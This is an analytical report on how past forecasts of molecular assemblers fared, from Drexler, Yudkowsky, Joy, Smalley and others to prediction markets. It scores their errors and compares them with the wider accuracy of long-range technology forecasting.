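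Den Otter also asked why uploading would take another 25 years if assemblers arrived in 2015 and were as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky answered that 2040 was his date for uploading without nanotechnology, and that four years might be enough with it. He had attributed the 2040 date to an article by Ralph Merkle, but den Otter had looked it up and could not find the date there. Yudkowsky checked and agreed. The article was about mapping the brain's wiring, and he could only say that he remembered seeing 2040 somewhere. He used the same date in the *Plan* a few months later.

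In that August exchange, Yudkowsky himself came close to raising the strongest objection to his plan. He wrote that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up "two years earlier", and that he might be as naive about AI as he accused Zyvex of being about weapons. He hoped that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to misuse it on the way. He presented this as a guess, but the rest of his plan depended on it.

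### Joy's twenty years

Bill Joy (2000), the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could use these technologies with little more than knowledge. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would quite likely come by 2020.

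Joy had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon until 1999, when a physicist showed him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as parts of a circuit, was becoming practical. Like Merkle and Kurzweil, he treated smaller components as evidence that assemblers would follow. Joy was less confident than Yudkowsky, saying "quite likely" rather than 95 per cent, and he predicted a "breakthrough" rather than a working assembler. Nobody had announced even a breakthrough by 2020.

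Joy took the opposite position from Yudkowsky and wanted scientists to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky's remark about Saddam Hussein is the obvious objection, since a voluntary ban restrains only the people who respect it. If assemblers are far off, there is more time to negotiate a ban that binds everyone, which helps Joy's case, but it is also harder to persuade anyone to start negotiating.

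### Bostrom's order without a date

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, ranks sudden catastrophes roughly by probability and puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Bostrom thought destructive replicators would be easier to make than a defence against them, so there would be a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready.

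Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to come first. But he argued from an asymmetry between the two technologies and not from a calendar. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever happens. If it survives them, the superintelligence can advise on policy and speed up the development of defences, which shortens the period of vulnerability. Assemblers would do little to make superintelligence safer. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, and assemblers have a 20 per cent chance if they come first but only 2 per cent if a friendly superintelligence is there to help:

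- Assemblers first: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 per cent chance of survival.
- Superintelligence first: 0.70 × 0.98 = about 69 per cent.

Neither line includes a year, so the missed forecasts don't undermine the argument. It still depends on the assumptions that the superintelligence would be willing to help and that building it sooner would not make it more dangerous.

The arrival date of assemblers matters again when someone proposes to rush the development of superintelligence. Suppose that rushing raises the danger from superintelligence from 30 to 40 per cent. The chance of survival is then 0.60 × 0.98, or about 59 per cent. This is higher than the 56 per cent chance if assemblers come first, so rushing is worthwhile if they would otherwise have done so. If assemblers are decades away, a careful project would have come first anyway, with a 69 per cent chance of survival, and rushing lowers that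 chance by ten percentage points with no benefit. The case for Yudkowsky's plan to finish by 2010 therefore depended on assemblers arriving early. Bostrom's preference for developing superintelligence before assemblers does not depend on this, but without a date it gives no reason to hurry.

Besides his guess of 2010 in *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky had an argument that did not depend on a date. He described two stable states for civilisation, superintelligence and extinction. Any other state eventually changes, so humanity must end up in one of these two, whether it takes a thousand years or a billion. If each year brought a 2 per cent chance of superintelligence and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, superintelligence would come first about two times in three, however long it took. A later assembler improves those odds by lowering the yearly risk of extinction before it arrives.

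The weak point in the argument is the claim that only two states are stable. A world that had learned to control both technologies, as Joy hoped, would also be stable, and so would one with reliable defences. Yudkowsky ruled out defences because he was sure that attackers would always overcome them. Forty years of missed forecast dates don't show whether he was right, because nobody has yet had an assembler to use for attack or defence.

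## Did outside scientists, sceptics and forecasting platforms do better?

Scientists outside Drexler's circle who named a year for the assembler did no better than he did. The people with the best records either refused to name a year or bet against the early dates, and few of them said when they expected an assembler.

### *Wired*'s panel of 1995

In 1995 *Wired* asked five people, some insiders and some outsiders, when the first molecular assembler would arrive, so the two groups' forecasts can be compared directly.

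| Panelist | Background | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | chemist, Rice University | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | chemist, Syracuse University | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | computer scientist in Drexler's circle | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | author of *Engines of Creation* | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | materials scientist, North Carolina State University | 2025 |
| Average | | 2011 |

All five predicted years have passed without an assembler. Brenner's prediction came closest. The three outsiders' predictions average 2010 and the two insiders' average 2012 or 2013, so the outsiders were, if anything, slightly more optimistic. But three people are a poor sample, especially when their answers span 25 years.

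Smalley, who gave the earliest date, later became Drexler's best-known critic. *Wired*'s definition may explain part of his optimism, since it described a device able to grip, rotate and position molecules and didn't mention a wide range of products. On the loosest reading he was nearly right, because in 1999 Lee and Ho picked up carbon monoxide molecules with a probe and put them where they wanted. His answer still counts as a miss, because the question was about a "molecular assembler", a term Drexler had defined nine years earlier, and nobody would have used it for Lee and Ho's microscope.

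### How Smalley went from 2000 to never

By November 1997 Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering buckminsterfullerene, a cage-shaped form of carbon, no longer gave a date. He was the keynote speaker at a Foresight conference in Palo Alto, where the journalist David Pescovitz asked him, for the article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, how long the field would take to get going. Smalley said there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He thought success would seem very far away until "some morning you wake up and there it is in the newspaper".

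Richard Smalley named two obstacles to a universal assembler. The first, "fat fingers", was that a robot hand made of atoms can't be smaller than the atoms it handles. The second, "sticky fingers", was that the hand would bond to its load and fail to let go. He also said that a reaction typically involves 10 or 20 neighbouring atoms, each free to move in three directions, so the hand would have to control as many as 60 motions at once. But with a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip, he told Pescovitz, "then I think you can do it".

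Smalley also doubted that assemblers would be small enough to produce much. Promises of endless abundance assume a machine about a micrometre across. If each one took up a cubic centimetre instead, he said, a coffee cup full of them would need years to make anything. Suppose the cup holds 250 cubic centimetres, each assembler places a million atoms a second, and the product is a gram of carbon, or 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms:

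- 250 assemblers of a cubic centimetre each would take 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or about six million years.
- 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> assemblers of a cubic micrometre each would take 200 seconds.

Size therefore matters a great deal for abundance but not for level 3, since a single large, slow assembler would still be an assembler.

By 2003, when he and Drexler argued in print, Smalley had gone in eight years from expecting an assembler within five years to expecting none. The introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate* reports that he did not think Drexler's assemblers were physically possible, and that he had made his case in lectures and in a September 2001 *Scientific American* article. He also believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field. That gave him a reason to state his case strongly, but it doesn't weaken his chemical argument.

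His 1997 answer has held up best. The 2026 carbon-placement experiments count against the broadest version of the "sticky fingers" objection, because the tip molecule usually released its carbon at prepared sites. If other laboratories confirm this, sticking does not rule out at least one reaction, though an assembler would need many.

### "Not soon" and "never"

Chemists had doubted the assembler well before Smalley did. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (summer 1990), the journalist Simson Garfinkel put Drexler's ideas to chemists at MIT. The chemists did not go as far as the article's heading, "Chemistry says it can't happen". Robert Silbey objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's designs. Rick Danheiser said that some structures in the design for a mechanical computer "can't possibly exist", though he also thought the enthusiasts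 were helping chemistry by making it glamorous. James Nowick, who was finishing his doctorate, complained that Drexler made predictions without producing results.

Garfinkel's own objections were broader. He argued that an arm could easily pick up a single atom but might not have enough energy to release it. He also argued that the arm would have no way to find its target, because visible light has a wavelength 50 to 100 times the size of a molecule and a machine that made X-rays would break apart. He conceded that an assembler could be more complicated than anything in nature and still be possible, since the same was true of a laptop.

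Nobody quoted in the article gave a date. In his reply, Drexler wrote that chemists and physicists think like scientists, not engineers, and so pay more attention to present research than to future machines. That may well be why they gave no dates, and their caution served them well. Danheiser described a more modest version of the robot submarine that enthusiasts wanted to send through the bloodstream. It was a large molecule with an antibody at the front to find cancer cells and a piece of snake venom to kill them, and it would not need to copy or repair itself. Doctors now use the same basic idea to treat several cancers, with antibodies that carry toxic drugs.

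A sceptic who said in 1995 that nobody would have an assembler by 2015 made a forecast that could have failed and didn't. "Never" is different, because every year without an assembler also fits the view that one will arrive in 2060. Suppose someone in 1986 gave "never" a 50 per cent chance and spread the other 50 evenly over the next hundred years. After forty years without an assembler, 30 of those 50 points remain, and the chance of "never" rises to

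50 ÷ (50 + 30) = 62.5 per cent.

The record supports "never" a little, then, but it supports "not soon" much more.

The two sides also disagreed about which machine they were discussing. Smalley, Richard Jones and the Royal Society all criticised Drexler's proposals, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, and Drexler replied that they had misunderstood him. He called the literal idea of building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularisation, and said that atomically precise manufacturing did not include a universal assembler. If so, critics could be right that nobody will ever build a universal assembler but wrong about a more limited machine.

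Clear forecasts that molecular assemblers would not arrive soon are rare. The science columnist Willett (1996), in *Nanotechnology 1996*, came close. He noted that predictions ranged from 15 to 50 years, which he called "another way of saying nobody knows when–or even if". Treder reports, without citing a source, that mainstream scientists moved their forecast from "not until at least 2050" to around 2030. If that account is accurate, they replaced a forecast that has not yet been proved wrong with one that probably will be within a few years.

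### Roco's four stages

The closest thing to an official timetable came from Mihail Roco, the senior adviser on nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* sets out his four overlapping stages:

1. Passive nanostructures, such as zinc oxide particles in sunscreen, began after 2000.
2. Active nanostructures, which change during use, began in 2005. One example is a particle that releases a drug only at diseased tissue.
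3. Systems of nanostructures, such as three-dimensional circuits that partly assemble themselves, would follow from around 2010.
4. Molecular nanosystems, in which different molecules act as separate devices and work together, would come "after 2015–2020".

The fourth stage sounds most like Drexler's vision. Roco compared it to the proteins in a cell, but expected it to work faster and in far more environments. It could lead to extremely small computers and robots, and perhaps to anti-ageing treatments.

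Roco dated the fourth stage only to "after 2015–2020", so the forecast can't be judged late unless someone adds a deadline and decides what counts as reaching the stage. He defined the stages by industrial prototypes and early commercial products, so a laboratory demonstration would not be enough. A reasonable test is whether, by the end of 2030, a company has a prototype in which several kinds of molecule do different jobs together without depending on water. David Leigh's programmable molecule of 2017 would fail because it was one kind of device in a university laboratory. Even a prototype that passed might not be an assembler, because the definition does not require it to position reactive molecules.

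Roco's economic forecasts are not much easier to check. He expected products that incorporate nanotechnology to contribute about $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015, and the industry to employ about two million people. The dollar total depends on whether one counts the full price of a product, such as a tennis racket, or only the value of the carbon nanotubes in it.

Calvin Shipbaugh, a physicist at the American research organisation RAND, was more careful in an article for US Army logistics officers, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *RAND to US Army*. He wrote that if someone could develop a full assembler in 10 to 20 years, and a useful replicator soon afterwards, the army would gain an impressive ability to supply itself in the 2020s. He gave no probability, so he was advising the army to watch the field, not predicting an assembler. He was also a senior associate of the Foresight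 Institute, so he was not much of an outsider.

### Bets on the Feynman Grand Prize

The Feynman Grand Prize, for a tiny robot arm and a tiny adding device, was specific enough to bet on. Hal Finney created a claim about it on the Foresight Exchange, an online game unconnected with the Foresight Institute. According to *Idea Futures*, more than 1,500 players bet play money there on over 200 questions. Finney's claim would pay 0 if someone won the prize before 2000, 100 if nobody had won it by 2100, and an amount in between, depending on the year, if someone won it between those dates. In October 1998, Finney reported that the price corresponded to a win in the early 2020s.

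That price was more optimistic than it looks. It is an average, and the outcome "never" pulls it up strongly. Take a price of 22, which corresponds to 2022, and suppose that the players saw a 10 per cent chance that nobody would win by 2100. That possibility contributes 10 points, so the remaining 90 per cent must contribute 12, and

12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 13.

The players would then have expected a winner, if there was one, around 2013 on average.

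The Foresight Institute's senior associates bet real money in their own market. *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) gives its prices for three deadlines. In each range, the lower number is the highest price anyone would pay for a coupon worth 100 if the claim came true, and the higher number is the lowest price at which anyone would sell one.

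| Someone wins the prize by | After the 1999 gathering | After the 2000 gathering |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 |
| 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
| 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 |

The midpoint of the quoted prices implied an even-odds date of about 2018 in 1999 and about 2016 a year later. Both are close to Drexler's 2015, as one might expect from a market open only to the institute's supporters. The organisers put the stakes in a stock-market fund, so people could bet on a distant date without giving up investment returns. The market was small, and the 2000 gathering added only $1,300. One person there thought a win by 2015 nearly certain and bought every coupon on offer below 90, before others pushed the prices back down.

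Robin Hanson, the economist who later criticised *Radical Abundance*, offered to sell "Prize won by 2010" at 30, because building 32 copies of each device within ten years seemed "quite challenging" to him. In July 2000 another associate, Robert Bradbury, had said that he would be very surprised if the research organisation Mitre did not win the prize within three or four years. Chris Hibbert, who helped to run the market, suggested that Bradbury bet on it. Bradbury said most of his money was committed elsewhere, and Hanson replied that he could surely spare $20. The prize was not won by 2010, so anyone who took Hanson's offer lost the whole stake.

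The associates also became less confident that someone would build reliable computing elements by protein synthesis by 2015. They put the chance at 81 to 94 per cent in 1999 and at 50 to 60 per cent in 2000. In Foresight Institute's *help with if claims on protein synthesis*, one of the people responsible for the wording asked experts whether "protein synthesis techniques" was defined well enough that people on both sides would still agree on its meaning when the claim came due. Few of the forecasts made since 1986 are worded clearly enough to meet that standard.

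### Metaculus and Manifold

Users of forecasting websites currently put the chance of something like an assembler by 2040 at roughly 40 to 60 per cent. Metaculus users enter probabilities directly, while Manifold users mostly trade with play money. The Metaculus question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* concerns only proof of feasibility, which could come before a working assembler.

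Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* has much more detailed criteria. The machine must contain at least 1,000 atoms other than hydrogen and at least ten types of component, more than 90 per cent of them between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. It must copy itself within 72 hours with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and two independent groups must confirm the result.

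Other Manifold questions use three terms from the researcher Ben Snodin. "Core" atomically precise manufacturing means nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products. The "complex" kind is essentially a nanofactory. The "consequential" kind is a complex system that makes its own weight in products every three days, for $1,000 a kilogram or less. Accrue's *Eccentricity*, a list of one Manifold user's questions, adds a general assembler "as imagined by Eric Drexler".

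| Platform | Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | proven feasible | 2030 | 24% | 19 | December 2024 |
| Metaculus | proven feasible | 2040 | 56% | 19 | December 2024 |
| Metaculus | proven feasible | 2050 | 77% | 19 | December 2024 |
| Manifold | self-replicating assembler | before 2040 | 47% | 35 | July 2025 |
| Manifold | self-replicating assembler | before 2040 | 53% | 36 | February 2026 |
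| Manifold | core manufacturing | before 2030 | 14% | 16 | November 2025 |
| Manifold | core manufacturing | before 2040 | 59% | 3 | March 2025 |
| Manifold | complex manufacturing | before 2040 | 41% | 13 | May 2026 |
| Manifold | consequential manufacturing | before 2030 | 13% | 15 | May 2026 |
| Manifold | consequential manufacturing | before 2040 | 45% | 19 | April 2025 |
| Accrue | general assembler | before 2035 | 32% | 14 | June 2026 |

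These numbers deserve little weight because each came from just three to 36 people, and Manifold's traders must wait years for a reward in play money. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but it can only have checked this on questions that have already closed.

The prices are also inconsistent with each other. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* orders possible futures from simple atomic precision to self-copying factories, and notes that the milder ones must be likelier because each later scenario adds assumptions. By the same logic, consequential manufacturing can't be likelier than complex manufacturing, yet for 2040 it is priced at 45 per cent and complex manufacturing at 41. For 2030, its price is almost as high as that of core manufacturing, as though cheap mass production would follow the first working system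 almost at once. The prices come from different months, which may explain a gap of a few points, but not why traders consider such different achievements almost equally likely.

Another problem with the self-replication question is that the machine only has to copy itself, so a self-copying chemical system might settle the question as "yes" without being an assembler. One commenter asked why existing work with RNA didn't already qualify. The error limit is also very loose. If each copy kept 99 per cent of the correct structure of the one before and still worked, only about half of the structure would be correct after 70 generations.

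AI probably accounts for much of the optimism about 2040. Manifold cites Snodin's estimate of a 1 to 2 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose traders accept the 2 per cent and also see a 70 per cent chance of such AI arriving in time. A price of 45 per cent then implies that, if the AI does arrive, they put the chance of consequential manufacturing by 2040 at

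(0.45 − 0.30 × 0.02) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 63 per cent.

In Manifold's market *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take*, traders bet on how many days will pass between the first AI that matches or beats the best humans at every mental task and the first general assembler. "Other" covers cases where an assembler is physically impossible or arrives before such an AI.

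## How far off were the forecasts, and is that unusual?

Every assembler forecast whose date has passed was too early. The typical error so far is at least 11 years, and it grows by a year with each year without an assembler. That is a poor record, but technology forecasts made decades ahead are often poor, especially for physical machines.

### The forecasts in one table

The table measures each error from the last year the forecast allowed, which favours the forecasters. It assumes that nobody builds an assembler in the last weeks of 2026. It leaves out the date that Yudkowsky attributed to Drexler, and statements too vague to score, such as Roco's fourth stage. It includes an earlier version of Kurzweil's forecast for the 2020s, from *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003).

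| Made in | Forecaster | Date | Kind of forecast | Outcome at December 2026 | Minimum error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | 1996–2036 | range | open | – |
| 1992 | Drexler | 2007 | sum of steps, low confidence | missed | 19 |
| 1993 | Merkle | about 2013 | conditional on "right decisions" | missed, if the condition held | 13 |
| 1994 | Drexler | 2014 | planning date | missed | 12 |
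| 1995 | Smalley | 2000 | single date | missed | 26 |
| 1995 | Birge | 2005 | single date | missed | 21 |
| 1995 | Hall | 2010 | single date | missed | 16 |
| 1995 | Drexler | 2015 | single date | missed | 11 |
| 1995 | Brenner | 2025 | single date | missed | 1 |
| 1998 | Zyvex | 2003–2008 | range | missed | 18 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2009 | single date, demonstration | missed | 17 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2019 | single date, commercial use | missed | 7 |
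| by 1999 | Yudkowsky | by 2010 | latest date | missed | 16 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | before 2015 | latest date, nanowar | missed | 12 |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | 2002–2020 | 95 per cent range | missed | 6 |
| 2000 | Joy | by 2020 | "quite likely", breakthrough | missed | 6 |
| 2003 | CRN | by 2015 | "likely" | missed | 11 |
| 2003 | CRN | by 2020 | "almost certainly" | missed | 6 |
| 2003 | Phoenix | by 2033 | "very little doubt" | open | – |
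| 2003 | Kurzweil | 2020s | decade | open, but very unlikely | – |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | 2014–2024 | range, "plausible" | missed | 2 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2025 | most likely year | missed | 1 |
| by 2008 | Merkle | 2010–2020 | trend he distrusted | missed | 6 |
| 2008 | CRN | by 2025 | "almost certainly" | missed | 1 |
| about 2008 | Hall | 2019–2028 | range | open, but very unlikely | – |
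| 2013 | Burke | 2040–2042 | single scenario | open | – |

All 21 misses are open-ended. The forecast date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, so the error is still growing. Drexler's forecast of 2015 is 11 years off so far, but if the first assembler appears in 2040, it will have been 25 years off.

The *Wired* panel of 1995 shows how this affects an average. Its five members were wrong by at least 26, 21, 16, 11 and 1 years:

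(26 + 21 + 16 + 11 + 1) ÷ 5 = 15 years.

The panel expected to wait 16 years on average for an assembler, and 31 years have already passed. If the first one were built in 2040, the average error would rise to 29 years.

A small error in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a good forecast. Brenner's error is one year so far, but it could still grow to fifty. The forecasts made after 2003 look better than the earlier ones mainly because they have had less time to go wrong. For now, the table can only show which forecasts were too early, because none can turn out to be too late until someone builds an assembler.

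### Fixed dates and receding dates

Forecasters can fail by keeping to a date until it passes, or by repeatedly postponing it so that the wait never gets shorter. The complaint that assemblers are "always 20 years away" describes the second pattern. One way to test it is to compare forecast horizons, the number of years between a forecast and the date it names. The next table uses the middle of each range and CRN's middle category ("likely" or "more plausibly"), and leaves out planning dates and outer limits.

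| Made in | Forecasters | Horizons (years) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | Drexler, Merkle, *Wired* panel | 5, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30 | 15 |
| 1998–2000 | Zyvex, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Joy | 7.5, 11, 20, 20 | 15.5 |
| 2003–2008 | CRN (twice), Freitas and Merkle, Hall, Kurzweil | 9.5, 12, 15, 15.5, 20 | 15 |

The median forecast wait was the same in the first group and the last, whereas it would have fallen by about 12 years if the field had been closing in on a fixed date. The complaint is therefore right about the field as a whole, although the wait is closer to 15 years than 20. In February 2026 Manifold's traders put the chance of a self-copying assembler before 2040 at 53 per cent, which places even odds roughly 14 years away.

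Individual forecasters behaved less uniformly. Six of them gave two dates that one can compare, at least roughly:

| Forecaster | First date | Second date | Years between statements | Years the date moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 2020 (in 2003) | 2025 (in 2008) | 5 | 5 |
| Hall | 2010 (in 1995) | 2019–2028 (about 2008) | 13 | 9 to 18 |
| Merkle | 2013 (in 1993) | 2014–2024 (in 2004, with Freitas) | 11 | 1 to 11 |
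| Kurzweil, nanobots | about 2030 (in 2005) | mid-2030s (in 2024) | 19 | about 5 |
| Yudkowsky | 2010 (by 1999) | 2010 or earlier (in 2000) | about 1 | 0 |
| Drexler | 2015 (in 1995) | 2013 (about 1999, second-hand) | 4 | –2 |

CRN's forecast date moved a year later for every year that passed. Hall's did much the same if one takes the middle of his later range, but his second forecast answered a harder question. In 1995 *Wired* had asked him only about a first assembler, while in 2008 he was writing about machinery that reproduces itself. Yudkowsky's and Drexler's dates barely moved over the few years for which there is evidence. New forecasters were mostly responsible for keeping the field's predictions a steady number of years away.

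A receding date isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose that an assembler needs one lucky discovery, with a 4.5 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance of success within 15 years is then about 50 per cent, and it stays at 50 per cent for the next 15 years however long people have already waited. On those assumptions, the chance of getting from 1992 to 2026 without an assembler is

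0.955<sup>34</sup> ≈ 21 per cent,

which is hardly a refutation. But this defence is not open to someone who reached the date by adding up engineering steps, as Drexler did in 1992, because completing a step should shorten the wait. Even someone who was waiting for a lucky discovery should have begun to suspect, after three decades, that the yearly chance was lower than 4.5 per cent.

### Scoring the probabilities

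The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

(p − outcome)<sup>2</sup>,

where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

CRN gave words, not numbers, so scoring it requires a guess about what the words meant. If "likely" by 2015 means 70 per cent and "almost certainly" by 2020 means 95 per cent, the scores are:

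- "likely": (0.70 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.49
- "almost certainly": (0.95 − 0)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.90

The exact readings matter little, because any probability above 50 per cent scores worse than a coin flip if the event doesn't happen. Yudkowsky's forecast from 2000 needs no interpretation, because he put at least 95 per cent on nanotechnology arriving by 2020, which gives him a score of at least 0.90 for that deadline.

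The Foresight Institute's senior associates did better at first. Their market included three bets on whether the Feynman Grand Prize would be won by 2010, 2015 or 2020. The midpoints of the 1999 prices score an average of 0.18 across the three bets (lower is better). The 2000 prices average 0.26, slightly worse than a coin flip.

A single Brier score of 0.90 can't separate overconfidence from bad luck, since a forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time when claiming 95 per cent will get that score once in 20 attempts. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could also have earned a perfect score so far by putting the chance of an assembler at zero for every deadline.

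The 21 misses amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Yudkowsky started his own estimate from Drexler's date of 2015, three of the misses are Merkle's, and several of the other forecasters knew each other and read the same books. More importantly, all the forecasters were predicting much the same breakthrough, so one unforeseen difficulty could make every one of them wrong.

The surviving quotations probably also favour bold forecasts. A writer looking for an embarrassing forecast will repeat "almost certainly by 2020", whereas a chemist who said "not in my lifetime" gave no date to put in a table. Vague wording is another problem, because someone has to decide whether Joy's "breakthrough" belongs in the same list as a nanofactory.

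### How well do long-range forecasters usually do?

Technological forecasts often fail. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so.

The best-known modern test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". He counted an item as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45 per cent passed. Cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers did best, while human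 hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, although he admits that the passage is ambiguous and that the book disclaims any attempt to predict. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to 83 per cent, so they must have put the first list higher than that. If they gave every item on it 90 per cent, their average Brier score was

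0.45 × (0.90 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 0.55 × (0.90 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.45,

close to the 0.49 for CRN's "likely". By this measure, CRN's overconfidence was nothing new.

Military forecasters appear to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 made during the 1990s by five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were half right. A technology passed if someone had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Based on this result, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) recommended long-range forecasting to NATO planners.

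Many of those forecasts were for technologies less ambitious than an assembler, such as a mortar shell that steers itself to a target, which improves on a weapon armies already have. Some even predicted that a technology, such as laser weapons, would *not* be available. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research makes sufficient progress" into "will be available". The same treatment would turn Drexler's tentative estimate of fifteen years into an unqualified prediction of 2007.

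They report that an even higher share of forecasts, 89 per cent, pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. The assembler forecasts would also meet that standard, because researchers have made progress in mechanosynthesis and a company is funding more research.

At the other extreme, Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which 14 per cent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, against 38 or 39 per cent of shorter ones. To count as a success, an event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the named year. A forecast therefore failed if the technology arrived much too early, but it would have counted as a success in the military study. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent.

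The 30 per cent rule is sometimes more lenient on assembler forecasts than the table above. Drexler's 1995 forecast had a 20-year horizon, so the rule would have allowed it six more years, and it would have failed at the end of 2021. But Brenner's 30-year forecast would have until 2034, and Kurzweil's forecast of 2025 until 2031.

Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. The assembler forecasts have all erred in the same direction, but they all concern the same event, so this is weaker evidence against the forecasters than errors about separate events would be. If 21 futurists in 1967 had predicted human hibernation by 2000, all 21 would have been wrong in the same direction. It is fairer to compare the assembler with a single item on Kahn and Wiener's list, and more than half of those items failed.

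The studies agree better about which technologies are hard to forecast. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects. Forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets scored only 0.50. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. An assembler is a physical machine with no such trend, so it belongs in the harder group.

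Better-qualified forecasters might not have done much better. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. The *Wired* panel fits that finding, since both insiders and outsiders were wrong. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, which graded political forecasts made 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on changes to national borders.

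Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala similarly reported in 2012 that experts' predictions of human-level AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Drexler may yet be right that assemblers are possible, even though his dates were poor.

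### Why Kurzweil's graders disagree

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. Other people's grades range from about 3 to 42 per cent, depending on which predictions they chose and how they counted.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

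The book's forecasts for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, Armstrong's volunteers rated 12 per cent true, another 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false. The share of these twenty-year forecasts rated at least weakly true was roughly half that of the ten-year forecasts.

The programmer Dan Luu was much stricter. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as written, so a prediction of two things failed if only one happened. Of the 59 he could grade, four were right, or 7 per cent. He didn't grade the two forecasts of machines built atom by atom because he didn't want to look them up. Both failed, and including them makes the score 4 out of 61, still 7 per cent. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's score was ordinary for the profession.

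Luu also objected to how people read the 12 per cent figure for 2019, which is the share of all the volunteers' verdicts that were "true", not the share of predictions. If one averages the verdicts on each prediction first, only 3 of 105 predictions round to "true". He is right about what the 12 per cent means, but under his alternative a few verdicts of "false" can keep a prediction from rounding to "true" even when most graders chose it. The 3 per cent therefore reflects disagreement among the graders as well as Kurzweil's accuracy.

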